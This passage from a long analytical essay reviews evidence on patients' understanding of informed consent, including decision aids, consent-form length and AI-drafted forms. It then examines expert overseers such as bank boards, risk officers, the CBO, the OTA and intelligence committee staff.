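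Forgetting can also be a problem in its own right. A trial participant can use her right to withdraw only while she remembers it. A surgical patient who forgets which symptoms are dangerous may not return to hospital in time.

Hope is hard to separate from misunderstanding. A woman with incurable cancer may know the facts and still tell an interviewer that a cure is "a little likely", because she doesn't want to say otherwise. Kashur and colleagues mention a related suggestion, that patients may recall side effects poorly because they find them unpleasant to accept. Sam Horng and Christine Grady (2003) proposed distinguishing three things that studies often confuse: misunderstanding the purpose of a trial, misjudging the chance of benefit, and hoping for the best. Only the first two are errors, since a patient can understand that her chance of benefit is 5% and still hope to be in that 5%.

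Hope may weaken patients' control over their care if it affects what they choose as well as what they tell interviewers, and an earlier study by Weeks and colleagues (1998) suggests that it can. Among 917 people in hospital with advanced lung or colon cancer, those who expected to live at least six months were more likely to prefer treatment aimed at extending life over care aimed at comfort. The study cannot prove that the expectation caused the preference, since people who want to fight the disease may also talk themselves into optimism. Still, the finding makes it risky to dismiss inaccurate answers as mere hope.

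Patients who fail a comprehension test may also understand the facts that matter to them, if the test covers what its writer thought important. When Atal and colleagues sat in on 20 consent discussions, 12 of the women asked whether the drug was safe for their babies. A woman who got a good answer to that question may have had what she needed, even if she could not later explain the rules on compensation. The legal test of materiality supports this view, because it depends on what a patient in her position would consider important. Researchers could apply it by asking patients which facts would have changed their minds, and then testing whether they had those facts right.

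This defence does not apply to the heart patients, because preventing a heart attack is a benefit that would decide the matter for many of them. It also fails for people who do not know they may refuse, whatever else they care about.

Some patients prefer not to know the details. One woman in the Irish study said that she had faith in her consultant, and that if he was happy for her to take part then so was she. The UK Supreme Court accepts that a patient may decline to discuss the risks. Trusting a doctor can be a sensible decision if the doctor wants what the patient wants. However, Rothberg and colleagues also asked cardiologists about hypothetical patients, and 43% of those who saw no benefit from a stent in two of the cases said they would go ahead anyway.

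## Better explanations, and protections that do not depend on them

When patients understand a treatment poorly, doctors can explain it better. Regulators, courts and hospitals can also protect patients who still misunderstand it. Researchers have tested better explanations in hundreds of trials but have much less evidence on most of these protections.

### Decision aids

A decision aid is a leaflet, video or website that sets out a patient's options, with the likely benefits and harms of each, and helps her decide which of these matter most to her. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), a review by Cochrane, which pools the results of medical trials, covers 209 randomised trials with 107,698 participants. The trials compared people who used an aid with people who received usual care.

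| Outcome | Effect of a decision aid | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, out of 100 | 11.9 points higher | 10.6 to 13.2 |
| Accurate idea of the risks | 1.94 times as likely | 1.61 to 2.34 |
| Informed choice that fits the patient's values | 1.75 times as likely | 1.44 to 2.13 |
| Leaving the decision to the clinician | 0.72 times as likely | 0.59 to 0.88 |
| Regret about the decision | No clear difference | 3.1 points lower to 0.6 higher |

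These gains are large, and using an aid during a consultation lengthened it by only 1.5 minutes on average. But if 30 patients in 100 would have had an accurate idea of the risks without an aid, using one would raise that number to about 58, leaving about 42 still misinformed.

The result for choices that fit patients' values is less certain, and it could improve even if nobody chose differently. A choice counts only if it is informed, so a patient who would have chosen the operation that suited her anyway is counted as a success once she knows enough about it.

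Evidence is mixed on whether decision aids change which treatments patients choose. In the previous edition of the Cochrane review, Stacey, Légaré and colleagues (2017) found that people who used an aid were about 14% less likely to choose major elective surgery. *Patient decision support interventions for candidates considering elective surgeries* (2023) pooled 58 trials with 14,981 adults and found no clear effect. Patients given decision support were 3% less likely to choose the invasive treatment, with an interval from 10% less likely to 4% more likely. The two results are compatible if the true reduction is small.

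An aid can also change which patients have surgery without changing the overall rate. If it leads ten patients in a hundred to decide against an operation and ten others to decide for it, the rate stays the same although twenty people receive a different treatment. The 2023 analysis gives some reason to suspect this, because the effect on choices varied with the type of surgery.

### Longer conversations, plainer forms and videos

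Patients tend to overrate their own understanding, as Atal and colleagues found, so some doctors check it with teach-back, also called repeat-back. The doctor asks the patient to explain the operation in her own words, then goes over anything the patient got wrong.

*Enhancement of Surgical Informed Consent by Addition of Repeat Back* (2010) reports a trial with 575 surgical patients at seven American veterans' hospitals. Patients who repeated the information back scored 71.4% on a comprehension test, against 68.2% for the others. The gain was small, and repeating back may not have caused all of it, because doctors also spent 2.6 minutes longer with these patients. According to ScienceBlog's *Study finds patients benefit from thorough discussion of recommended operations*, the surgeon Aaron Fink said that longer discussion together with repeating back had the strongest influence on comprehension.

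Perhaps few doctors use the method. *Utilizing the "teach-back" method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* cites a 2021 survey in which 17% of hospital doctors in training routinely asked patients to explain their discharge plans.

*Improving understanding in the research informed consent process*, a 2013 review, concluded that improved consent forms and longer discussions did most to improve understanding. According to *The CORBEL matrix on informed consent in clinical studies* (Colombo, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2021), the review's pooled results showed that longer discussions raised understanding by 0.53 standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread, and improved forms raised it by 1.73. On a test with a standard deviation of 20 points, those gains would be about 11 and 35 points.

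A gain of 35 points from rewriting a form is hard to believe. *Supporting informed clinical trial decisions* mentions two later studies, which found only that people who read simplified forms understood no less than people who read standard ones. An earlier review listed by Colombo and colleagues also warned that patients who did well after being quizzed might only have memorised the answers.

*A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms* (Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of length more carefully. The researchers asked 334 American adults to imagine joining a trial of a stroke-prevention drug and gave each one of three consent forms. The longest form came from a real trial.

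| Form | Words | Reading level (US school grade) | Correct answers | Identified the drug's most common risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 pages | 7,080 | 10.7 | 65.7% | 31.1% |
| 14 pages | 3,941 | 6.0 | 79.3% | 68.2% |
| 3 pages | 1,376 | 5.3 | 69.3% | 57.3% |

The 14-page form worked best. The three-page form was as easy to read, but its readers scored no better overall than readers of the original, perhaps because it covered some of the tested material too briefly. At least 93% of every group felt well informed, including the group that got a third of the answers wrong. The participants were healthy and had nothing at stake, so real patients might read more carefully, or be too worried to take much in.

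Results for video are inconsistent. *The effectiveness of visual-based interventions on health literacy in health care* pooled ten studies and found that people understood more from a video than from written information, but not significantly more than from a conversation with a doctor. *An informational video for informed consent* reports a trial with hip replacement patients. Those who saw the video before surgery understood the operation better than those who did not, yet 86% of both groups thought they had fully understood it.

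*Audiovisual Augmentation of Electronic Consent to Improve Consent Rates and Comprehension* (Gouda, Glover and colleagues, 2026) found no benefit from adding a 13-minute video to an 11-page online consent form. The trial's 1,535 participants were deciding whether to join a real study of heart disease and obesity. Among those who agreed to join after reading only the text, 87% passed the comprehension test, which left little room for the video to improve comprehension. The researchers did not test people who declined.

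*Digital tools in the informed consent process* suggests that interactive programs work better than plain videos. A benefit was reported in 13 of 14 studies of interactive tools for clinical procedures, compared with 16 of 22 studies of videos. But a study counted as a success if the program or video improved any one outcome, such as satisfaction.

Better explanations have mostly not changed how many people join research. The 2013 review found no harm to enrolment, and Emanuel and colleagues found no significant difference in how willing people were to join. These results should reassure researchers who fear that clear explanations will deter people. They are less encouraging for participants' control, because what people learned may have made little difference to their decisions.

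### Consent material written by language models

A doctor can now have a language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, draft or simplify a consent form in seconds. *Enhancing Patients’ Informed Consent Through AI* (Dababneh, Hébert and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies published between 2020 and 2025. Most graded documents or answers to sample questions, and only five looked at AI in the process of obtaining consent.

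Models tended to write above the recommended reading level unless researchers asked for something simpler. In one study, asking for simpler text lowered ChatGPT's writing from a twelfth-grade level to between seventh and eighth grade. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* describes a similar improvement in forms from 15 American medical centres. But in a Korean study of liver surgery, reviewers thought the description of risks was worse after a model simplified it. A reading-level formula cannot detect this problem because it counts things like syllables and sentence length.

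Models also invent information. Dababneh and colleagues cite a study in which 37% of ChatGPT's references did not exist. *Quality, readability, and information fidelity* describes a test of a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-pro, at a Beijing hospital. Three specialists compared its consent texts for 70 patients with texts by the patients' doctors, without knowing which texts the model had written. They gave the model's texts a median quality score of 60, against 50 for the doctors', and rated them higher on risks, benefits and alternatives. However, 27% of the model's texts contained invented information, and none of the doctors' texts did. A patient who depends on the text for her knowledge of the treatment would struggle to notice an invention, so a doctor would need to check each text.

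Few studies have tested whether patients understand more. None of the document studies in the surgical review showed better comprehension. Dababneh and colleagues report a trial in which patients understood a procedure's risks better with AI assistance than when a doctor led the consent process, but they had some concerns about bias in all the randomised trials they reviewed. *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* describes a survey in which more than 80% of participants said GPT-4's summaries of cancer-trial forms helped them understand. This is weak evidence because it relies on participants' own ratings.

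*Evaluating the ability of AI chatbots to provide informed consent information* found that chatbots explaining cancer operations almost never checked whether the user had understood. A hospital could presumably instruct a chatbot to use teach-back, which would take no staff time, but researchers would still need to test patients afterwards.

### Licensing and liability

Some protections work for patients who understand nothing about their treatment. A surgeon's licence can be one, because examiners have already tested the surgeon. Exam scores can also give some warning of later problems. Robyn Tamblyn and colleagues (2007) followed 3,424 Canadian doctors and found that those with lower communication scores in the licensing examination later received more complaints. But a licence sets only a minimum standard, and most of the testing takes place early in a doctor's career.

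Doctors face the threat of a lawsuit throughout their careers, but patients rarely sue. Russell Localio and colleagues (1991) identified 280 patients injured by negligent care in New York hospitals and found that eight had filed claims. One likely reason is that injured patients often cannot tell negligence from bad luck.

Neither protection does much against an unnecessary operation that goes well, because the surgeon is qualified and the patient recovers with no injury to sue over.

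### Second opinions

A second specialist may notice that an operation is unnecessary, and has less reason to recommend it if someone else will perform it. Velma Payne and colleagues (2014) reviewed studies of patients who sought a second opinion. The second doctor usually agreed with the first, but 10% to 62% of second opinions, depending on the study, led to a major change in diagnosis, treatment or outlook. In an American programme with 6,791 patients, Ashley Meyer and colleagues (2015) found that second opinions changed the diagnosis in 15% of cases and the treatment in 37%.

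These figures probably overstate how often first opinions are wrong in general, because people with doubtful or difficult cases are more likely to seek a second. Eugene McCarthy and Geraldine Widmer (1974) studied patients whose doctors had recommended elective surgery. Consultants failed to confirm about 30% of the recommendations when patients chose to get a second opinion, and about 18% when a health plan required one.

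When two doctors disagree, the patient cannot judge which is right, but she can still follow a simple rule, such as having the operation only if both recommend it. Suppose each surgeon would recommend surgery to 95% of patients who need it and 20% of those who don't. If the surgeons err independently, the rule lowers the share of patients who get surgery from 20% to 4% among those who don't need it, and from 95% to 90% among those who do. The rule helps much less if both surgeons learned the same mistaken belief.

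### Published surgical results

In the early 1990s New York State began publishing death rates after heart bypass surgery, first for hospitals and then for individual surgeons. State researchers adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were. Edward Hannan and colleagues (1994) reported that the adjusted death rate fell from 4.2% in 1989 to 2.5% in 1992. William Ghali and colleagues (1997) found a comparable fall in Massachusetts, which had not published such rates, so at least part of New York's improvement may have had other causes.

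Publishing surgeons' results can also lead them to avoid risky patients. David Dranove and colleagues (2003) concluded that report cards in New York and Pennsylvania had shifted bypass surgery towards healthier patients and left sicker ones worse off. In England, however, Abigail Vallance and colleagues (2018) found no sign that bowel-cancer surgeons had begun to avoid high-risk patients after their results became public. Deaths within 90 days of planned operations fell from 2.8% to 2.1%.

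Patients made little use of the figures. When Eric Schneider and Arnold Epstein (1998) surveyed 474 people who had had bypass surgery in Pennsylvania, only 12% had known about the state's report before their operation. Fewer than 1% knew their surgeon's or hospital's rating and said it had much influence on their choice. Any benefit therefore came mostly from surgeons and hospitals reacting to their own results, which protects even patients who never read the report.

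Death rates for individual surgeons are also unreliable over short periods. Suppose a good surgeon loses 2% of his patients, a poor one loses 4%, and each operates on 150 people a year. If a regulator investigates anyone with at least seven deaths in a year, it has about a 3% chance of investigating the good surgeon and only about a 39% chance of investigating the poor one. With three years of data and a threshold of 15 deaths, it has about an 80% chance of catching the poor surgeon and about a 4% chance of wrongly investigating the good one, but by then the poor surgeon will have operated on 450 people.

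A low death rate is also no evidence that the operations were necessary. A surgeon who operated on many healthy people would have one too.

### Ethics committees and the right to leave

An ethics committee normally reviews a medical study before it recruits anyone, and can reject a study whose risks are too high for its likely value. This review gives volunteers some further protection, even if they mistake research for treatment and nobody corrects them.

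There is little evidence on how well this works. Lura Abbott and Christine Grady (2011) reviewed research on American committees and found no study that had measured how well the committees protected participants. The US Government Accountability Office ran a small test and described it to Congress in 2009. Its investigators invented a study in which surgeons would pour a large quantity of gel into patients' abdomens. Two committees rejected the proposal, but a third, run by a company called Coast IRB, approved it. So a sponsor who could choose between committees might have found one willing to approve a dangerous study.

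Committees can also make explanations worse. Emanuel and colleagues note that committees review consent forms but not the conversations in which staff explain a study. Committees often require standard passages, which average 463 words and an eleventh-grade reading level.

A participant needs very little understanding to refuse or withdraw. She only has to know that she has the right and feel free to use it, though withdrawing is of little use after an operation.

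### How much a patient must understand

Philosophers disagree about whether someone who fails a comprehension test has consented at all. In the best-known account, Tom Beauchamp and James Childress base consent on autonomy. They hold that a person acts autonomously if she acts intentionally, with understanding, and free from controlling influences (Kaye 2020, *Why 'understanding' of research may not be necessary for ethical emergency research*). On this view, an honest explanation is not enough if she does not understand it.

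In routine surgery, this standard casts doubt on the consent of many of the heart patients who expected a stent to prevent a heart attack, even if their doctors had explained its purpose. That seems reasonable, since a planned operation usually leaves time to ask a patient what she expects from it and correct any misunderstanding. The standard is much harder to meet in emergency research, where a patient in pain may have only minutes to decide. If researchers had to wait until she understood, they could hardly study emergency treatments.

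Kaye, an obstetrician who writes about research on emergencies in childbirth, argues that understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for valid consent and that researchers must weigh it against other values. But he also says participants need to know that a trial addresses an uncertainty, involves experimentation and may not benefit them. His argument therefore supports lowering the standard of understanding more than it supports abandoning it. For instance, he thinks a participant needs to grasp only the basic idea of randomisation, and that failing to understand it does not necessarily invalidate her consent.

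*Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (Manson and O'Neill, 2007) treats consent as a waiver. Cutting someone open is normally a serious wrong, and a patient who consents waives her claim against it for a particular surgeon and purpose. She needs to know what she is permitting, and nobody may deceive or coerce her, but she doesn't need a full account of the treatment.

This suits routine surgery, where most patients know roughly what the surgeon will do to them. It suits emergency research less well, because a participant in a randomised trial also waives her ordinary claim to have a doctor choose her treatment for her own good. To do so knowingly, she would have to understand that the trial does not assign treatment on that basis, which is the feature of trials that participants find hardest to understand.

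Joseph Millum and Danielle Bromwich's *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* (2018) separates what a doctor must disclose from what a patient must understand. The doctor must disclose facts that could affect the patient's decision, because withholding them would be a way of controlling that decision. But for her consent to be valid, the patient needs to understand only that the doctor is asking for permission, what she would be permitting, and how to give or refuse permission.

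Their account explains why the rural participants in Mali who did not know they could refuse are a more serious case than people who forgot a side effect. It also means that a doctor in an emergency can obtain valid consent with a short explanation, if the patient grasps those few points. The account is weaker for routine surgery. Suppose a cardiologist realises that his patient expects a stent to prevent a heart attack and does not correct her. He seems to control her decision much as he would by hiding the facts, so she has little real control even if her consent is valid.

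Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider's *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) makes the more practical objection that laws requiring disclosure fail almost everywhere, from mortgages to medicine. People dislike making unfamiliar decisions and receive far more information than they can use, while lawmakers keep adding to it because disclosure looks cheap. Ben-Shahar and Schneider think most people would do better with simple advice.

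Emanuel and colleagues' results for the 21-page form support this criticism, but their results for the 14-page form and the trials of decision aids count against giving up on disclosure. The problem may be disclosure that nobody has tested on readers. Replacing information with advice also brings back the original difficulty in routine surgery, because the adviser may be the surgeon who would operate.

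Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument is strongest in emergencies, where American regulators already allow some research without consent. Under a 1996 rule, researchers may enrol patients with life-threatening conditions if existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, there is no time to obtain consent, and the patients themselves stand to benefit. An ethics committee must approve the study, a separate committee must monitor the data, and researchers must consult the community beforehand. They must also inform the patient or her family as soon as possible and let her leave the study. A surgeon planning a hip replacement six weeks ahead has time to inform the patient, so the justification for emergency research does not apply.

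## Giving the principal experts of its own

A patient who doubts her surgeon's advice can ask another surgeon to check it. Boards and legislatures can arrange such help permanently by choosing members who already understand the work or by hiring expert advisers.

An expert helps only if he can see what the agent is doing, answers to the principal instead of the agent, and is listened to. A technical adviser to the surveillance court in 2006, for example, would have needed access to the NSA's alert list itself, because the agency's reports described it wrongly. Suppose an adviser would recognise 80% of the harmful proposals he examined. If he sees only half of the harmful proposals, and the principal acts on only half of his warnings, he stops 20%. If the agent can dismiss him and he keeps quiet to protect his job, he stops none.

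Banks are a good place to test this remedy because directors' careers are mostly on public record and the crisis of 2007–08 exposed within two years which banks had taken bad risks.

### Bankers on German and Spanish boards

Large German banks have a supervisory board, separate from the management, that appoints and monitors the top managers. Hau and Thum (2009), in *Subprime Crisis and Board (In-)Competence*, looked up the careers of 593 supervisory board members at the 29 largest German banks, 13 of which were state-owned. They scored each member on 14 yes-or-no questions about education, finance and management. Among members who represented the owners, scores differed sharply between the state-owned banks and the others.

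| Experience of owners' representatives | Private banks | State-owned banks |
|---|---|---|
| Had worked in a bank | 37% | 14% |
| Had worked in financial markets | 37% | 10% |
| Had worked in US financial markets | 21% | 3% |

Politicians and officials held many of the state banks' seats, and almost none of them had any financial experience.

Hau and Thum then compared each board's average score with its bank's losses from January 2007 to September 2008, which they could establish for 25 of the banks. Banks whose boards had more finance experience had smaller losses for their size. Education and management experience made no significant difference. Hau and Thum report that an increase of one standard deviation in finance experience was associated with 46% lower losses, but they treat a change in a logarithm as a percentage. An exact conversion gives about 37%. They also put state banks'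 losses at three times those of private banks in one place and at 73% to 110% higher in another. This apparent contradiction disappears when the second estimate is converted exactly, because it then puts state banks' losses at two to three times those of private banks.

State banks differed from private ones in more than their boards. Some observers thought state banks had no profitable line of business and bought risky securities to make up for it. To isolate the effect of board expertise, Hau and Thum used only the differences in expertise that they could predict from state ownership and political appointments, which a bank's chief executive could not have arranged, and their result held. But this method works only if state ownership and political appointments affected losses solely through the board's expertise, and a bank without a profitable business might have taken similar risks under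 a board of experts.

A 2009 German law required supervisory boards to have the knowledge to do their job. Hau, Radach and Thum (2024), in *Is Insufficient Supervisory Board Competence a Risk Factor for Banks?*, scored the boards again in 2023 and found only a slight improvement at the 17 banks that remained. The regulator had rejected very few candidates since 2010. The law let it judge whether a candidate understood the bank's business, but the test was too vague to give the regulator much power to refuse anyone.

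Spain's savings banks, the cajas, had no shareholders. Their boards were made up of representatives of local government, depositors, employees and founders. *Did Good Cajas Extend Bad Loans?* (Cuñat and Garicano, 2010) compares the backgrounds of the people who had chaired the cajas since 2001 with the share of each caja's loans that had gone bad by July 2009. That share averaged between 4% and 5%.

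Across 37 cajas, a chair's banking experience was associated with a bad-loan rate 1.2 percentage points lower, and postgraduate education with a rate 1.0 points lower, while having held public office was associated with a rate 0.8 points higher. Cajas with better-qualified chairs had also lent less to property developers and builders during the boom. The sample excludes one caja that the Bank of Spain had taken over, because its accounts were not comparable. When it is included, the result for postgraduate education is no longer significant.

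The chair of a caja usually helped to run it, so this is evidence about the competence of agents as much as of overseers. The expertise of the other board members made no clear difference. Cuñat and Garicano suggest that the boards may have been too weak to restrain the executives, in which case adding a few bankers would have achieved little.

### American directors who knew more and risked more

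In the United States, financial expertise on boards was associated with more risk-taking. Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2010), in *Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking*, studied between 193 and 322 financial institutions a year from 2003 to 2008, each with at least $1 billion in assets. They counted an independent director, meaning one who is not part of management, as a financial expert if he worked in finance, held a financial post in another kind of company, taught a subject such as accounting, or invested professionally. In 2003, 22% of independent directors qualified, and about a quarter of the institutions had no independent director who did.

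Institutions with a larger share of experts took more risk before the crisis, according to measures based on market prices. Among large banks, those with more experts also held less capital to absorb losses. Their shares did somewhat better than others' in 2006 and worse in 2007 and 2008. This link with crisis performance was firm only for large banks, and in the full sample it disappeared once the researchers accounted for each institution's property lending and funding.

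Banks that wanted to take risks might have recruited experts to help them do so. Minton and colleagues found no sign that powerful chief executives had picked experts who would approve whatever they proposed, but they could not rule out other differences between the banks. Their results may also depend on their broad definition of an expert. Nuno Fernandes and Eliezer Fich, who instead counted directors' years of banking experience, got very different results.

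Hau and colleagues list about 17 later studies and conclude that competent boards are generally associated with better performance. Their list includes several mixed or contrary results, but it omits the work of Minton and colleagues and *Impact of Supervisory Board Members’ Professional Background on Banks’ Risk-Taking* (Froneberg, Kiesel and Schiereck, 2015). In that paper's sample of 200 German cooperative banks, more financial expertise on the board was associated with more risk and no better performance.

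### Losses that fall on somebody else

Minton and colleagues' result makes sense if expert directors knew that shareholders could gain from risks whose losses fell on other people. Economists call this risk-shifting, and it is possible because shareholders can lose only what they have invested. A bank borrows most of its money, so its depositors and other creditors bear any further losses unless taxpayers rescue them.

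*Bank Governance* (Becht, Bolton and Roell, 2026) gives the example of a bank that has assets of $30 and owes $30, so its shares are worth nothing if it closes today. The bank can spend $10 on a project that has a 10% chance of returning $80 and otherwise returns nothing.

| | Without the project | If it succeeds (10%) | If it fails (90%) | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders receive | $0 | $70 | $0 | +$7 |
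| Creditors receive | $30 | $30 | $20 | −$9 |

The project destroys $2 on average, but a director who serves the shareholders should vote for it, and understanding the figures better will make him more confident in doing so. Creditors would normally charge such a bank more or refuse to lend to it. Deposit insurance and the hope of a government rescue give them less reason to do either.

If boards behaved like this before 2008, they controlled their banks and used that control for the shareholders, and an extra expert would have helped them do it. Becht and colleagues therefore want to change whom the board serves, for instance by giving creditors seats on it or paying executives partly in debt that loses value if the bank gets into trouble.

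They cite evidence that shareholders do gain from risk. American savings banks owned by their customers took less risk in the 1980s than those with shareholders. In 2020 regulators restricted large American banks' dividends, which kept more money in the banks as a cushion. The banks' shares fell and their debt rose in value, and the reverse happened when regulators relaxed the limits. New Century, a subprime lender, moved into riskier loans after interest rates rose in 2004, while raising the share of profits it paid to shareholders from 5% to 90%. But a study of fragile Italian banks found that they reduced their risks in a crisis.

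None of this proves that directors approved dangerous positions because they understood them. In *Why Bank Governance is Different* (2011), the same three economists reported no direct evidence that shareholders had either insisted on or opposed more risk before the crisis. The 2026 paper states that shareholders actively encouraged risky strategies, but most of its new evidence shows who gained from risk, not what directors knew when they voted.

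### Ignorance or interest

Earnings before the crisis help to separate ignorance from risk-shifting as explanations. A bank that knowingly gambled for its owners should have earned more than others while the gamble was paying off, but there is no reason to expect this of a bank whose leaders did not understand their loans. Cajas whose chairs lacked postgraduate education had more bad loans in the crisis, and in 2006 they had earned about 0.2 percentage points less on their assets than other cajas. Cajas also had no shareholders to enrich. Ignorance therefore explains these results better than risk-shifting does.

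It also explains the German state banks better. Their public owners had guaranteed much of the banks' debt and so could not leave the losses to creditors, although the politicians on the boards did not pay personally. The banks were also less profitable than private ones before the crisis, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The American pattern fits risk-shifting. Banks with more expert directors did better in 2006 and worse afterwards, as they would if a gamble had paid off for a while. In the published version of their paper, *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (2014), Minton and colleagues concluded that the experts had supported more risk, consistent with shareholders' interests as they appeared at the time. They had earlier suggested that experts might simply be more comfortable with complicated securities. Overconfident directors would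 produce the same rise and fall in share prices. The German cooperative banks fit overconfidence better, because their members each have one vote however much they invest and put less pressure on directors for high returns. Froneberg and colleagues suspected overconfidence among the business owners on those boards.

Senior people at UBS and Citigroup did not know how large their banks' holdings were until the crisis had begun, so they could not have weighed the risk on anyone's behalf. Shareholders' desire for growth may still explain why nobody had checked.

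Credit Suisse has been cited both for and against putting banking experts on bank boards. In 2010 the rating agency Moody's reported that 62% of Credit Suisse's outside directors had banking experience in 2007, compared with 12% at UBS, which fared much worse in the crisis. But this is an anecdote about two banks. InvestmentNews' *Moody's: Too many bank boards don't know banking* mentions a third, JPMorgan Chase, which had no outside directors from the financial industry and is not usually counted among the crisis's failures.

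Credit Suisse collapsed in March 2023. Hau and colleagues blame a board that by then had too few bankers, and cite the 2015 appointment of a pharmaceutical executive as vice chairman. Becht and colleagues think the board served its shareholders too well. In 2017, after shareholders complained about pay, the board stopped rewarding executives for keeping the bank well capitalised and instead rewarded them for returns to shareholders.

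Risk-shifting does not explain the bank's largest single disaster well. In 2021 Credit Suisse lost about $5 billion when Archegos, an investment firm it had lent to, failed. The *Financial Times* reported that the bank had earned less than $20 million from Archegos in the previous year. Credit Suisse had enough capital to absorb the loss, so its shareholders bore it. A board that cared only about shareholders would have had strong reason to stop the arrangement if it had understood it.

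### Risk officers and whether anyone listens

Switzerland's financial regulator found that managers at Credit Suisse had overruled or ignored risk officers who raised concerns. Risk officers have the access that outside directors lack, but they are the managers' colleagues and often their subordinates.

Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli (2013) measured how much standing chief risk officers had at the 72 largest American bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks. According to Becht and colleagues, the study combined six facts about each company into one index: whether it had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was an executive, whether he was among the five best-paid executives, how his pay compared with the chief executive's, whether independent directors on the risk committee had financial experience, and whether that committee met more often than average.

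About 80% of the companies had a chief risk officer, but only 40% gave the officer executive rank and 20% put the officer among the five best paid. On average, the officer earned 31% as much as the chief executive. Companies that scored higher before the crisis had less risk of extreme losses, fewer bad loans and better results during the crisis. In normal times the score made little difference. The risk officer's pay relative to the chief executive's mattered most.

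Paying a risk officer more does not make him better at spotting bad loans, so the result suggests that his standing matters as well as his knowledge. It does not show that raising his pay would make a reckless bank safe. A cautious chief executive may both value his risk officer and avoid bad loans, and one who wants to take risks can pay the officer well and ignore him.

The chief executive can also dismiss the risk officer. Lehman Brothers, the investment bank that failed in September 2008, removed its chief risk officer in 2007, reportedly because the officer opposed its growing pile of risky investments. Silicon Valley Bank had no chief risk officer for eight months of 2022, and none of the seven directors on its risk committee had ever been a senior risk manager. A board that wants its own expert should at least keep the power to appoint and dismiss the risk officer, and meet the officer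 without the chief executive.

### The Congressional Budget Office

The US Congress created the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) in 1974, during a struggle with President Nixon over his refusal to spend money it had appropriated. Until then, members had depended heavily on the president's budget office for estimates of what policies would cost.

The CBO meets all three conditions unusually well. The law lets it request data directly from government departments. The leaders of the two houses appoint its director, and either house can dismiss him. It must also estimate the cost of nearly every bill that a committee sends to the full House or Senate, so members get its advice even when they don't know they need it. The office tells members what a bill would probably do to the budget but doesn't recommend policies, so members decide for themselves whether the bill is worth it.

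The CBO's own reviews have found its economic forecasts about as accurate as those of the administration and private forecasters. The CBO is most valuable to Congress when the administration has a reason to understate the cost of a particular bill. In 1994 President Clinton's officials expected his health plan to reduce the deficit by about $59 billion over six years, while the CBO estimated that it would increase the deficit by $74 billion. Clinton's own party controlled Congress, so the leaders who had appointed the CBO's director did not want this answer. The plan failed that year, though it had many other problems.

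Congress doesn't have to act on what its expert tells it. In 2025 the CBO estimated that a large tax and spending law would add about $3.4 trillion to deficits over ten years. Republican senators preferred to measure the bill against a baseline that assumed earlier tax cuts would continue anyway, which removed most of the cost from their estimate. They knew the CBO's figure but had the votes to proceed. Voters could also see both figures, which would have been impossible if only the bill's supporters had produced an estimate.

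### The Office of Technology Assessment

In 1972 Congress created its own body of experts on technology, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). The office wrote about 750 reports on subjects from lie detectors to missile defence. A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, oversaw it.

The OTA could disagree with powerful agencies. In 1984 it published a paper by Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became defence secretary, on President Reagan's plan to shoot down nuclear missiles from space. Carter had access to classified information and concluded that a near-perfect defence was too unlikely to base policy on. The Pentagon demanded that the OTA withdraw the paper, but the OTA asked outside experts to review it and stood by it. Congress kept funding the programme, but gave it less money than Reagan wanted.

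A new Republican majority stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1995, and it closed that September. It had cost about $22 million a year. Critics said that its reports took too long and repeated work done elsewhere, and some suspected it of favouring Democrats. Republicans had also promised to cut Congress's spending before making cuts elsewhere. In *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996), the political scientist Bruce Bimber argued that the office had survived for two decades by staying neutral between the parties. Neutrality kept it from making enemies but also meant that few members of Congress would fight to keep it.

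The CBO has angered both parties too, but Congress would find it much harder to close because CBO estimates are part of the procedure for passing a budget. Members could pass a law on technology without reading an OTA report. A principal can easily drop an adviser it doesn't have to consult, especially when the advice helps by preventing mistakes, since that benefit is hard to see.

### Hiring from the agency

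The OTA could recruit from universities, and the CBO hires economists who have never worked for the departments whose programmes they study. The congressional intelligence committees have fewer people to choose from. Hardly anyone outside the intelligence agencies knows how they run a covert action or store intercepted calls, because this is secret. At least a third of the committees' professional staff have come from the agencies.

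These staff members make up for some of the inexperience that Amy Zegart found among legislators. A former NSA analyst may know which database to ask about and recognise an evasive answer. But she may also share her old employer's view of what is normal, trust former colleagues more than she should, or hope to work there again. People also move from committee staff to the agencies. George Tenet was staff director of the Senate intelligence committee before he joined the CIA's leadership and became its director in 1997.

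Banks face the same difficulty. Hau and Thum gave board members extra points for having worked at the bank they now supervised, because they would know the bank better. They concede in a footnote that such members might also be less independent.

Whether an insider is worth hiring depends on how often her loyalties keep her from reporting what she recognises. Suppose a former officer recognises 80% of improper programmes but reports only half of those, or 40% of the total. She is still more useful than an outsider who recognises 30% and reports them all. If she reports only a third of those she recognises, her total falls to 27% and the outsider is the better choice. A committee that employs one of each, working independently, would learn of 58% of improper programmes in the first case and 49% in the second. These figures overstate the insider's value if the programmes she keeps quiet about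 are the worst ones, perhaps because her friends ran them.

Former officials do not always protect the agencies they oversee. Daniel Jones, who led the Senate committee's study of CIA detention, had worked for the FBI, so he understood intelligence records but did not have to judge his own former colleagues. His case suggests that a committee can reduce bias by having former officials investigate agencies they never worked for.

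The Senate committee has also sought advice from experts outside government. In the late 1990s it set up a Technical Advisory Group of scientists and engineers, who warned that the NSA was falling behind changes in communications technology. People from industry could see this because they understood the technology the NSA was trying to intercept. They would have been less able to notice that the agency was breaking a rule about its own records, because that requires knowing how its analysts work.

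## Relying on outsiders to report trouble

Expert advisers cost money and can examine only a few programmes at a time. A principal can also wait for complaints from people affected by the agent's work. These people far outnumber any staff a legislature could hire, and the legislature doesn't have to pay them.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

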